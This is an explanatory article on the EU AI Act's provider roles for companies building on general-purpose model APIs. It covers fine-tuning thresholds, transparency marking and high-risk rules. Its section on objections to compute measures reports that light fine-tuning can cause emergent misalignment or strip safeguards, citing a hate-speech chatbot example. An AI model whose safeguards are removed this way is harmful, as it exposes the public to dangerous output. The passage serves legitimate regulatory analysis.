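# Does building on a model's API make a company a general-purpose AI provider under the EU AI Act?

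## What do "model", "system" and "provider" mean in the EU AI Act?

Companies that build products on models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini are usually providers of AI systems under the EU AI Act. Building on these models almost never makes a company a provider of a general-purpose AI model, which is a different role with different duties, though many companies believe it does.

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages until August 2028. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by risk. The Council and the European Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the Parliament's research service. The law therefore has two sets of rules, one for AI systems based on risk and one for general-purpose models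 based on capability. For AI systems, the Act bans a few practices, puts heavy requirements on high-risk uses such as border control, and leaves most systems with no requirements. A handful of definitions in Article 3 determine which set of rules a company has to read first.

### A model and a system

An imaginary company in Lisbon sells hotels an assistant for their guests. A guest types a question about late check-out into a chat window. The company's software adds the hotel's rules, the guest's booking and standing instructions, then sends everything to Claude, a model made by the American developer Anthropic, through an API. An API is an interface for sending requests to a model that runs on someone else's computers and receiving its answers. The software checks the returned text against the booking and shows the guest a reply.

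In this example, Claude is the model, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns one text into another. The assistant is the system, which consists of the model, the chat window, the instructions, the link to the booking database and the checks. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* makes the same distinction by quoting recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. Under that recital, models are essential components of AI systems but become systems only with further components, "such as for example a user interface".

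Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The Lisbon assistant fits this definition well enough. Article 3 defines "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model".

### Two kinds of provider in one sentence

Article 3(3) defines a "provider" as anyone who develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and also places it on the market "under its own name or trademark", whether for money or free of charge. The definition therefore creates two roles, model provider and system provider.

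| | Model provider | System provider |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed | Develops an AI system, or has one developed |
| Market | Places that model on the EU market under its own name or trademark | Places that system on the EU market, or puts it into service, under its own name or trademark |
| In the hotel example | Anthropic | The Lisbon company |

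Both conditions in Article 3(3) have to hold for the same object. The Lisbon company meets them for the assistant, which it developed and sells under its own name. It does not meet them for Claude, the model inside the assistant, because it neither developed Claude nor had Anthropic develop it on its behalf.

Article 3(9) defines "placing on the market" as making a model or system available in the EU for the first time, and Article 3(10) defines making available as supply for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. Recital 97 lists APIs, software libraries, downloads and physical copies as ways of placing a model on the market. So a developer places its model on the market when it first opens its API to European customers, and a customer who starts using the API a year later does not place the model on the market again. The Commission also considers that companies building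 on someone else's model do not place that model on the market, except where its developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU.

"Putting into service" applies only to systems. Under Article 3(11), it covers supplying a system to a user for first use and also a company's own use. A bank that builds an assistant on GPT for its staff can therefore be a system provider, even if it never sells the assistant. Under Article 2, the Act applies to providers that supply the EU market, wherever they are established.

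### When a model is "general-purpose"

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems. The definition applies however the developer brings the model to market, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

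The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), "the 2025 guidelines" from here on, add a numerical threshold that developers can check. As an indication, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) and it can generate language (including speech and computer code), images from text, or video from text.

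The figure of 10^23 FLOP is based on recital 98, which treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so one figure can represent both. According to the Commission, 10^23 FLOP is typical for a one-billion-parameter model trained on a large amount of data. The Commission proposed a different value in its public consultation but changed it after concluding that some of its reference models, which non-commercial groups had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative.

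The Commission calls computation "an imperfect proxy" for generality and gives examples. A model trained on a broad range of internet text with 10^24 FLOP is likely to be a GPAI model. A model that used as much computation but can only transcribe speech is not a GPAI model, even though it produces text and passes the numerical test. A chess model of the same size fails both the numerical test and the definition. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it is unusually general.

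The models that companies call through commercial APIs usually meet this test. The European Parliament briefing gives OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini as examples of GPAI models, and Claude is clearly one too. The Lisbon company's product therefore contains a GPAI model. Whether the company has any obligations for that model depends on Article 3(3).

### General-purpose systems, downstream providers and deployers

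The Act also defines a "general-purpose AI system", which is easy to confuse with a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model. Article 3(66) defines it as a system that is based on a GPAI model and can serve a variety of purposes, either directly or as part of other AI systems. An all-round office assistant built on GPT would be an example. Its maker is the provider of a general-purpose AI system rather than a model provider.

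Article 3(68) defines a "downstream provider" as a provider of an AI system that has an AI model built in, whether the model is its own or comes from another company under a contract. The Lisbon company is a downstream provider using another company's model, and Anthropic is one using its own model when it offers its chat application built on Claude. "Downstream" describes the company's place in the supply chain, and the term does not mean a provider of models.

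The hotel is a deployer, which Article 3(4) defines as anyone using an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Because of that exception, a guest who uses the system on holiday is not a deployer.

One company can hold several of these roles. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a study of software agents, notes that most agents run on models from a small number of suppliers, and it treats the duties for models as "conceptually distinct" from those for systems. If a model provider also develops an agent on its own model, both sets of duties apply. But building a system on another company's model does not by itself count as developing that model.

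The first revision of the Act did not change Article 3's definitions of provider, deployer, downstream provider, GPAI model or general-purpose AI system. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the whole Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that legislators rewrote the definition of "safety component" in that article and added definitions of small and medium-sized enterprises and "small mid-cap" enterprises.

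### What a model provider owes

A company that takes itself for a model provider will turn to Articles 53 and 54. In its questions and answers on the guidelines, the European Commission lists five duties there:

- Write technical documentation on the model and keep it up to date. It covers the architecture, the training process, the data, the computing resources and the energy consumption, and goes on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers.
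- Give downstream providers the information they need to build the model into their systems, such as its intended tasks, its technical specifications, its capabilities and its limits.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect the reservations by which rights holders keep their works out of such use.
- Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.
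- If established outside the EU, appoint an authorised representative in the Union before placing the model on the market.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties and the duty to appoint a representative if they do not monetise the model and it does not pose systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary.

The Lisbon company could not do most of this, because it has never seen Claude's training data and has no record of how much energy the training used. It benefits from the duty to inform downstream providers, because Anthropic has to inform the company.

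Article 55 adds duties for providers of GPAI models with systemic risk, the most capable class. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the figure in the general test, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Providers must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must also track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse. Under Article 52, they must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or they learn that it will.

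Under both the Act and the 2025 guidelines, these extra duties apply only to providers of models with systemic risk. One sentence in the European Commission's questions and answers implies that they apply to every model provider, but this is a drafting error.

### The standing of the 2025 guidelines

Much practical advice about the AI Act now relies on the Commission's 2025 guidelines, which are not law. The Commission states in them that they do not bind model providers and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. It says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, while still assessing each case on its facts. Only the Commission enforces model providers' duties, so a company that follows the guidelines is relying on the enforcer's published view, though a court could still disagree with it.

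The 10^23 figure appears only in the Commission's guidelines, as does the rule that a company which modifies a model becomes its provider only above a certain amount of computation. But the two conditions for being a provider are in Article 3(3) of the Act, so they would still apply if the Commission withdrew the guidelines.

The safe date to cite for the European Commission's guidelines is 18 July 2025, which the Commission's own page gives as the day of publication. The page offers the text in all 24 official languages. Other dates also circulate, including 19 November 2025, for a formal adoption under the number C(2025) 7719, and dates in 2026. The Commission approved the content of a draft in July, so a later formal adoption is quite possible, but its page doesn't mention one.

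### Fines and the start of enforcement

The duties of model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission had no power to punish breaches until 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can now demand information and documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore 15 million euros for any provider with turnover below 500 million, even a start-up with sales of two million, which helps to explain why small companies worry about whether they count as providers.

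The AI Office began to use its powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information to providers of GPAI models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a partner in a firm that acts as EU representative for such providers, and so writes from their perspective. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the recipients as leading AI developers and said that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and respect for copyright.

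## Who is the provider when a company builds on someone else's API?

When a company builds a product on a lab's API, the lab is the model provider and the company is normally a system provider. The Lisbon company, whose hotel chatbot runs on Claude, does not meet the first condition for being a model provider, which is developing the model. Anthropic trained Claude for its own purposes, and the Lisbon company pays only to use the finished model.

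A company can, however, become a model provider by commissioning a model. In one example from the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, actor B develops a model on behalf of actor A, and A is the provider because it places the model on the market. Likewise, if the Lisbon company paid a contractor to train a general-purpose model and released it under its own name, the company would be the model provider even though the contractor did all the training.

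Paragraph 57 of the guidelines covers the ordinary API case. An "upstream actor" that develops a model and first makes it available to a "downstream actor" on the EU market is the model's provider and has the duties for models. The downstream actor that builds the model into a system and markets that system "may be the provider of the system", with the duties for systems. Whether it is depends on whose name is on the product. If a hotel chain had the Lisbon company develop the chatbot and launched it under the chain's own name, the chain would be the system provider.

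In *General-purpose AI models*, the law firm CMS considers nearly the same case and concludes that a company that builds a model into a customer-facing chatbot and sells it under its own brand is only a system provider.

### A developer that uses its own model

Under Recital 97, when a model provider "integrates an own model into its own AI system" and markets the system, the model also counts as placed on the market, and the model duties apply on top of the system duties. The word "own" limits this rule to the model's developer, so it does not apply to the Lisbon company, which puts Anthropic's model into its system. The rule does cover Anthropic's chat application. It would also cover a lab that never opened an API and sold only a finished chatbot, which could otherwise avoid the model rules by keeping the model inside its products.

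The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists three conditions for the internal-use exception. The developer must use the model purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, the use must not affect people's rights, and the model must not pose systemic risk. A developer that trains a small model to sort its own meeting notes could rely on this exception, but one that uses its model to decide on customers' refunds probably could not.

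### Prompts, retrieval, tools, brand names and resale

Suppose the Lisbon company writes a twenty-page system prompt, the standing instructions its software sends with each request. It then adds retrieval, which searches the hotel's documents and puts the relevant passages into the request, and tools, which let the model change a booking or send an email. The guidelines' passages on downstream actors don't mention these techniques, but the answer follows from the Commission's test for modified models, which measures the computation spent on further training. Prompts, retrieval and tools involve no training and leave the weights unchanged, so the company does not become a model provider, however elaborate they get.

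Adding guardrails and retrieval around a model strengthens the case that a company is a system provider. In Conventus Law's *Taking The EU AI Act To Practice*, Oliver Belitz, a partner at the law firm Bird & Bird, describes a company that builds a workflow with its own purpose, guardrails and retrieval over internal documents, and calls a language model as one step among several. Belitz concludes that such a workflow will, on its face, look like a distinct AI system, even if only the company's own staff use it.

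Rebranding the model does not make the company its provider either. A company that calls its engine "Concierge One" and never mentions Claude has met part of the second condition in Article 3(3), but it still has not developed a model. The Act's rebranding rule, in Article 25, concerns high-risk systems, and the chapter on general-purpose models has no equivalent.

It is less clear what role, if any, a company has under the Act when it only resells access to a model. Suppose the company opens an API that passes hotels' requests to Claude and returns the answers unchanged. It is not the model provider, because it did not develop Claude and Anthropic had already placed the model on the EU market. But it also does not fit paragraph 57's description of a downstream actor, because it does not build the model into a system, and the Act defines "distributor" only for systems.

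A company that adds a plain chat window to the API access it resells is also hard to classify. Belitz argues that a company is a deployer if it only connects a thin interface to a finished system, passing prompts in and responses out, because it has developed nothing new. Under recital 97, however, adding a user interface can turn a model into a system, and a lab can supply a model through an API. The company's status therefore depends largely on whether the lab's API delivers a bare model or something closer to a finished system. Belitz would decide this case by case and accepts that even a comparatively thin build can make a company a provider. A company in this position would be prudent to assume that it is a provider.

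### When the developer has excluded the EU

In one situation, the Commission treats a company as the model provider even though it has not changed the model. Paragraphs 58 and 59 of the guidelines cover models that a developer first supplied outside the EU. For example, a lab in Singapore might sell API access to a software company in Seoul, which builds a chatbot and sells it to hotels in Spain. In the Commission's view, selling the chatbot also places the model on the EU market. The lab is then the model provider, even if it never sought a European customer.

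The lab can avoid this by excluding the model's distribution and use on the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way", including its integration into systems meant for that market. If the Seoul company sells its chatbot in Spain anyway, it counts as the provider of the model.

The wording of the licence or terms of service therefore matters. A licence that grants no rights in the EU and forbids use of the model there would very probably be clear enough. A licence that only withholds rights from companies based in the EU, but lets others sell products containing the model to European users, probably would not, because it still allows the integration that the developer has to exclude. A list of supported countries on a sign-up page is harder to judge, because it may restrict where customers are located without restricting where they sell. The question does not arise for the Lisbon company,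 because Anthropic sells API access in the EU.

The Commission wants all general-purpose models used in the EU to comply with the Act. But the rule is hard to reconcile with Article 3(3), because the Seoul company neither developed the model nor had it developed, and a court might reject the rule for that reason. Under the Act, a company that modifies a model has duties only for the modification. The Seoul company has modified nothing, so unless a court rejects the rule, it would apparently owe documentation and a training summary for the whole model. It could hardly produce either without help from a lab that wanted to stay out of the EU market.

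### Why the company is more than a deployer

Some companies make the opposite mistake and assume they are only deployers because the lab is responsible for the model. The hotel is a deployer, but the Lisbon company is the chatbot's provider because it developed the chatbot and sells it under its own name. If it were only a deployer, the chatbot would have no provider, because Anthropic supplied only the model.

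The mistake matters because several duties fall on system providers alone. Some of the dates changed in July 2026 with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main ones for a company that builds on an API are now these:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Measures to support AI literacy among staff (Article 4) | 2 February 2025; less demanding since 27 July 2026 |
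| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI (Article 50(1)) | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking generated content (Article 50(2)) | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before 2 August |
| Ban on systems that generate sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material (Article 5) | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk rules for sensitive uses such as recruitment (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
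| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

The literacy duty also applies to deployers. The new ban can affect a company that never intended to produce such images, because it covers image tools that foreseeably and reproducibly generate them and lack reasonable safeguards.

### Disclosure and marking under Article 50

Article 50(1) requires the Lisbon company to design its chatbot so that guests learn they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The details are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), an AI agent must also disclose on whose behalf it is acting. If the chatbot emails a restaurant to book a table for a guest, the restaurant should be able to learn that it is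 dealing with an AI and on whose behalf the AI is acting.

Article 50(2) imposes the harder duty, requiring providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. The amending regulation delayed this duty until 2 December 2026 only for systems already on the market before 2 August, though Mayer Brown gives the December date for all systems. That grace period has now ended. The duty applies whether or not the system contains a general-purpose model, and it covers a narrow tool that only drafts hotel replies, but not translation, spellchecking or source code.

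The lab can mark the output, but the company remains responsible for the marking. Belitz explains that the Commission lets a system provider rely on the lab's mark if the provider verifies that it meets the standard. William Fry's *Part 1 AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* adds that the Commission encourages model providers to mark output at model level, even where Article 50 does not formally bind them. This works fairly well for images. OpenAI's *EU AI Act* page tells customers that OpenAI's content carries signed metadata or invisible watermarks, which they can pass on without extra investment. OpenAI also offers an API for checking whether a signal is present.

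Marking is weakest for free-form text, which is nearly all that most chatbots produce. In late July 2026, Belitz found few text watermarks in use across the market and could not confirm that any lab applied one to text sent through an API. Under the Commission's code of practice on marking, which binds only its signatories, text of 200 tokens or more should carry a watermark (a token is a word or part of one). Many answers about late check-out are shorter than that. The law requires marking only "as far as this is technically feasible", which depends on the available technology and not on the company's budget. Where no adequate mark exists, Belitz advises companies to do what is feasible and keep a dated record of why they could do no more.

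A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized enterprises the limit is the lower of the two. A start-up with a turnover of two million euros could therefore be fined at most 60,000 euros. Model providers don't get this lower limit, so one of the same size could be fined up to 15 million euros.

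The supervisor is usually different too. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. It therefore supervises Anthropic's own chat application. A national authority would normally supervise the Lisbon company, unless its chatbot became part of a very large online platform or search engine.

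### High-risk uses and Article 25

A chatbot that answers questions about breakfast is not high-risk. If the Lisbon company used the same API to build a tool that ranks applicants for hotel jobs, it would be the provider of a high-risk system under the ordinary definition in Article 3(3). The European Commission's list of requirements for such providers includes risk management, logs, data governance, human oversight, instructions for deployers and registration in an EU database. Under Article 25(4), the company and Anthropic would also have to agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply. Tools on the market before 2 December 2027 generally come under these rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

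How a company describes its product can also make it high-risk. In draft guidelines of May 2026, the Commission uses a system's instructions, sales material and technical documents to establish what the system is for, Mayer Brown reports. Under the draft, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses. A company that sells an all-purpose assistant built on someone else's API therefore has good reason to exclude those uses in writing.

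Article 25(1) covers companies that did not build the system. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three cases:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

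Suppose a hotel chain takes the Lisbon company's guest chatbot and sets it to score job applicants. The chain becomes the provider of that high-risk system in place of the Lisbon company. The Lisbon company must still cooperate by handing over technical documentation, describing known limitations and giving access for testing. It does not have this duty if it clearly specified beforehand that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. Since July 2026, the Act has expressly listed breaches of these duties among those that can lead to a fine.

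In all three cases the company changes or rebrands a system and takes on the duties for a high-risk system. The Act does not classify models as high-risk. The hotel chain therefore has no duties under Article 53, and Anthropic is still the provider of Claude.

### What the lab owes the company

As a downstream provider, the Lisbon company is entitled to documentation on the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the documentation's contents, including the model's tasks, technical specifications and acceptable uses, what a company needs to integrate the model, and the type, origin and curation of the training data. The lab has to make this available proactively, but OpenAI directs customers who want its AI Act documentation to a request form, so in practice a company may have to ask.

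Article 89(2) lets downstream providers complain to the AI Office if a lab does not meet its duties. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), open since 31 July, accepts complaints in any official EU language about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, such as missing documentation. Complainants must explain why they qualify as downstream providers, give reasons for the complaint, and include enough information for the Commission to assess it. The Commission treats complaints as confidential but does not accept anonymous ones, which may deter a small company whose product depends on the lab it would report.

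## When does fine-tuning or modifying a model make a company its provider?

A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a model provider only if the change is significant. As a rough test, the European Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data, which changes its weights, and it ordinarily takes thousands of times less computation than that threshold. For example, the Lisbon company might fine-tune a model on old conversations with guests so that it answers in the tone hotels prefer.

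### The gap in the Act

No recital or article of the Act sets out when a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. Under recital 97, these models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", but the Act leaves open what kind of modification creates a new model, as the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. Under recital 109, the duties for a modified model should be limited to the modification. Article 25 has a rule on substantial modification, but only for high-risk systems.

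Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that Recital 109 can be read in two ways. It may only limit the original developer's obligations when that developer changes its own model, or it may mean that anyone who modifies a model can become the provider of the result. They find the second reading much stronger because the original developer often does not know what others do with its model, so under the first reading nobody would be responsible for a dangerous change. The Commission also takes the second reading, but sets a high threshold for becoming a provider.

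### The one-third criterion

In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission calls a company that changes another developer's model a "downstream modifier", as long as the company is not acting on that developer's behalf. The Commission then works in three steps:

1. The modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission bases this on its Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type.
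2. As an indication, the change is significant if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.
3. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original figure and cannot estimate it, a fixed number replaces it. For a model with systemic risk, the number is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

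The fixed numbers are only a fallback, but they are easy to mistake for the main rule because they are simpler to quote. A summary that gives 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the threshold for modifiers makes the rule look stricter than it is. A model that meets the Commission's numerical test for general-purpose models took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, so a third of its real figure is always higher than the fallback. A company that can find out or estimate that figure can therefore use more compute to modify the model before becoming a provider than one that cannot.

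The second step is only an indication, so under the guidelines a modification that used little compute could in principle still count if it changed the model drastically. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says more flatly that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it equates with crossing the one-third line.

### The calculation for an ordinary company

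Suppose the Lisbon company stops using Claude for some tasks and downloads an open model instead. The model has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights), and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines gives a formula for estimating training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The formula suits large "dense" language models, which use all their parameters for every token. The Lisbon company fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of hotel conversations.

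| | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Threshold | One third of the original training | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| The company's fine-tuning | 6 × 8 billion × 100 million | 4.8 × 10^18 |

The fine-tuning would have to be 50,000 times larger to reach the threshold. Even if the company knew nothing about the original training and had to use the fallback threshold, the fine-tuning would still have to be about 7,000 times larger.

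The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out. A company that fine-tunes a whole model of this kind exceeds the threshold only if it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did, which in this example is more than 5 trillion. Each pass over the same data counts. In one of the annex's examples, the Commission treats 61 billion tokens used 164 times as about 10 trillion.

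A company can also estimate its compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. For one model in the annex, the Commission assumes chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed. One such chip would finish the Lisbon company's fine-tuning in less than three hours, while a hundred would need eight weeks to reach the threshold. The company may use either method if it believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%.

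For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts as training compute only the computation that contributes directly to updating the parameters. For a model with systemic risk, it counts nearly all computation that improved the model's capabilities, including computation used to generate private synthetic data, even data that the company later threw away.

### Why the threshold is relative

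The first version of the rule was much stricter. In April 2025, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) proposed a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for companies that modify a model, a third of the 10^22 FLOP that would make a model general-purpose under the draft. For models with systemic risk, the threshold was about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The final threshold for the Lisbon company's model is 80 times higher than the draft's.

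Some commentary misses this change. The draft refers to a third of "the training compute threshold for the original model", which readers can easily take to mean a third of the original model's compute. Hacker and Holweg describe the draft that way. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the two versions, reports that the "same threshold applies" in the final text.

The European Commission explains the switch to a relative threshold by noting that training on the same data takes more computation for a large model than for a small one. Under the draft's threshold, a company could have trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 62 billion tokens without becoming a provider, but a model with 70 billion parameters on only about 7 billion tokens. The same data could therefore have made it a provider if it modified the larger model but not the smaller one. A relative threshold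 removes that difference. It is lower for small models, but modifying them also takes less computation, so the Commission doesn't expect it to discourage companies from working with them.

The relative threshold also produces odd results, because it depends on how much the original developer trained the model. A company that adds 2 trillion tokens of training to a model trained on 15 trillion stays below the threshold, but adding the same amount to a model of equal size trained on only 3 trillion puts it well above.

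The draft would also have applied its thresholds to developers that modify their own models, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* explained at the time. The Commission dropped this and now treats everything a provider does after the same large pre-training run (the long first stage of training) as part of one model. In the AI Office's questions and answers, the Commission explains that developers change their models all the time and often sell a retrained version under a new name, and that it is hard to define where one model ends and the next begins. The one-third criterion therefore applies only to companies other than the original provider.

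### Fine-tuning through an API

A company can also fine-tune a model without holding a copy of it. The company uploads examples through the lab's API, the lab runs the training on its own computers and keeps the new weights, and the company sends its requests to the adapted version. It isn't obvious whether the company or the lab has modified the model.

In footnote 12 of its guidelines, the European Commission leaves the question of who counts as the modifier to case-by-case assessment, but adds that control over the model's weights may be an important factor. The lab usually has that control, which suggests that it is the modifier. The adapted version would then still be part of the lab's own model, and the customer would remain a system provider.

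The counterargument is that the customer chose the data and the purpose, and the lab followed the customer's instructions when training the model. In the AI Office's answers, the European Commission accepts that the company running the training may not be the one in charge of it, and that the contract between the parties can help decide who is, so a lab's terms of service could matter.

In practice, the amount of compute will nearly always settle the question first. A customer of a closed model rarely knows how much compute its training took, so the fallback is likely to apply. If the model is in the systemic-risk class and has, say, 500 billion parameters, the customer would have to train it on more than a trillion tokens to reach 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more text than any hotel company has.

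### What a modifier above the threshold owes

Suppose a larger company trains the 8-billion-parameter model on another 6 trillion tokens and sells the result in the EU under its own name. It becomes a model provider, but recital 109 limits its obligations. According to the European Commission, its technical documentation and its information for downstream providers only have to cover the modification. Its copyright policy and training summary only have to cover the data it added. It does not have to reconstruct what the original developer did with the first 15 trillion tokens. If the company is established outside the EU, it also needs an authorised representative.

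These duties apply only if the modified model is still general-purpose. A model retrained so that it can do only one narrow task would no longer be covered by the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

A modifier's duties are much heavier if the original model was in the systemic-risk class. The Commission then presumes that the modified model is in the class too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the extra duties in Article 55. The Commission's April draft said that these duties are not limited to the modification and that the modifier must assess the risks of the modified model afresh. The final text omits that sentence but does not limit the Article 55 duties either. The *General FAQ*, which limits a modifier's duties to documenting its changes, is therefore accurate only for models outside the class.

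Under the draft, a modifier would also have had the full duties if its modification brought the model's total compute above 10^25 FLOP, the systemic-risk threshold, because nobody had yet assessed the model for systemic risk. The final section on modifiers has no such rule. If one company trained a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another added 2 × 10^24, the total would pass 10^25, but the modification would be less than a third of the original compute. The second company would have been a provider of a model with systemic risk under the draft, but it would apparently not be a model provider at all under the final criterion.

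If the second company added 4 × 10^24 FLOP instead, it would exceed the one-third threshold. It would then probably also have the systemic-risk duties, because Article 51(2) uses cumulative compute and the annex to the guidelines includes the compute used to produce any weights that a developer reuses.

### Objections to measuring computation

The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the result is. Hacker and Holweg point out that even a little fine-tuning can cause "emergent misalignment", a broad and unexpected worsening of a model's behaviour. A company can also remove a model's safeguards with very little training. In their example, an organisation fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech and creates a far more dangerous chatbot. If the organisation does not count as a model provider, nobody has to evaluate the modified model under Article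 55.

The Commission still uses computation for practical reasons. A company can check it without a laboratory, and a single number gives legal certainty. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, that many European businesses modify existing models and should not be "unduly burdened" when they make only small changes. In its April draft, the Commission went further and assumed that no downstream modification at the time significantly changed systemic risk. The final text omits that assumption, which would be hard to defend for a modification that removes a model's safeguards.

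Hacker and Holweg would keep the compute threshold and add a check of the modification's consequences. Under their proposal, a company that fine-tunes a model on well-curated industrial data would normally stay outside the model rules, while one that uses data full of hate speech would become a provider however little compute it used. The check would also cover prompts and retrieval, which the Commission's test does not, though they expect these to matter only in extreme cases, such as a retrieval system that draws on the files of a nuclear regulator. They would also treat a company that puts its own name on a model as the provider, by analogy with the rule for high-risk systems. Their test is more closely tied to risk than the Commission's, but every company that fine-tunes a model would have to make a judgement that an authority could later dispute.

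Another option is to measure the change in behaviour directly. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, set out how to do this. They wrote as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and their study does not represent the Commission's position. They would score the original and the modified model on the same set of capabilities and add up the differences, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss:

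d = |original score 1 − modified score 1| + |original score 2 − modified score 2| + ...

If d exceeded a set value, the modified model could count as new. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave that value to policymakers. They also describe comparing the two models' answers question by question, which can detect narrower changes but depends heavily on which questions are chosen.

Capability scores would not solve the problem of the hate-speech chatbot, because fine-tuning may change how a model tends to behave without changing its abilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise this and leave measuring such tendencies to later work. In April 2025, the Commission thought benchmarks were too immature to decide even whether a model is general-purpose. Its final guidelines leave open the possibility of using them for that purpose later.

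In practice, the modifier may not be able to find out the original model's compute. Developers must include the figure in their documentation for the AI Office, but it is not on the European Commission's list of what they must give downstream providers, so the company that needs it may have no right to it. Developers of open models often publish enough for an estimate. For closed models, the modifier can use the Commission's fallback, but only if it knows whether the original model is in the systemic-risk class, because the fallback's two fixed numbers differ by a factor of a hundred.

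The criterion also leaves a gap in the documentation of modified models. Suppose a small firm fine-tunes an open model on medical records, stays far below the threshold and sells access to the result. A clinic software company that builds on it can ask the original developer about the original model. But it has no clear right under Article 53 to learn what the small firm changed, because the small firm is not a model provider, and the original developer may not know about the modification. The Commission considers modifications below the threshold not usually significant enough to justify the duties.

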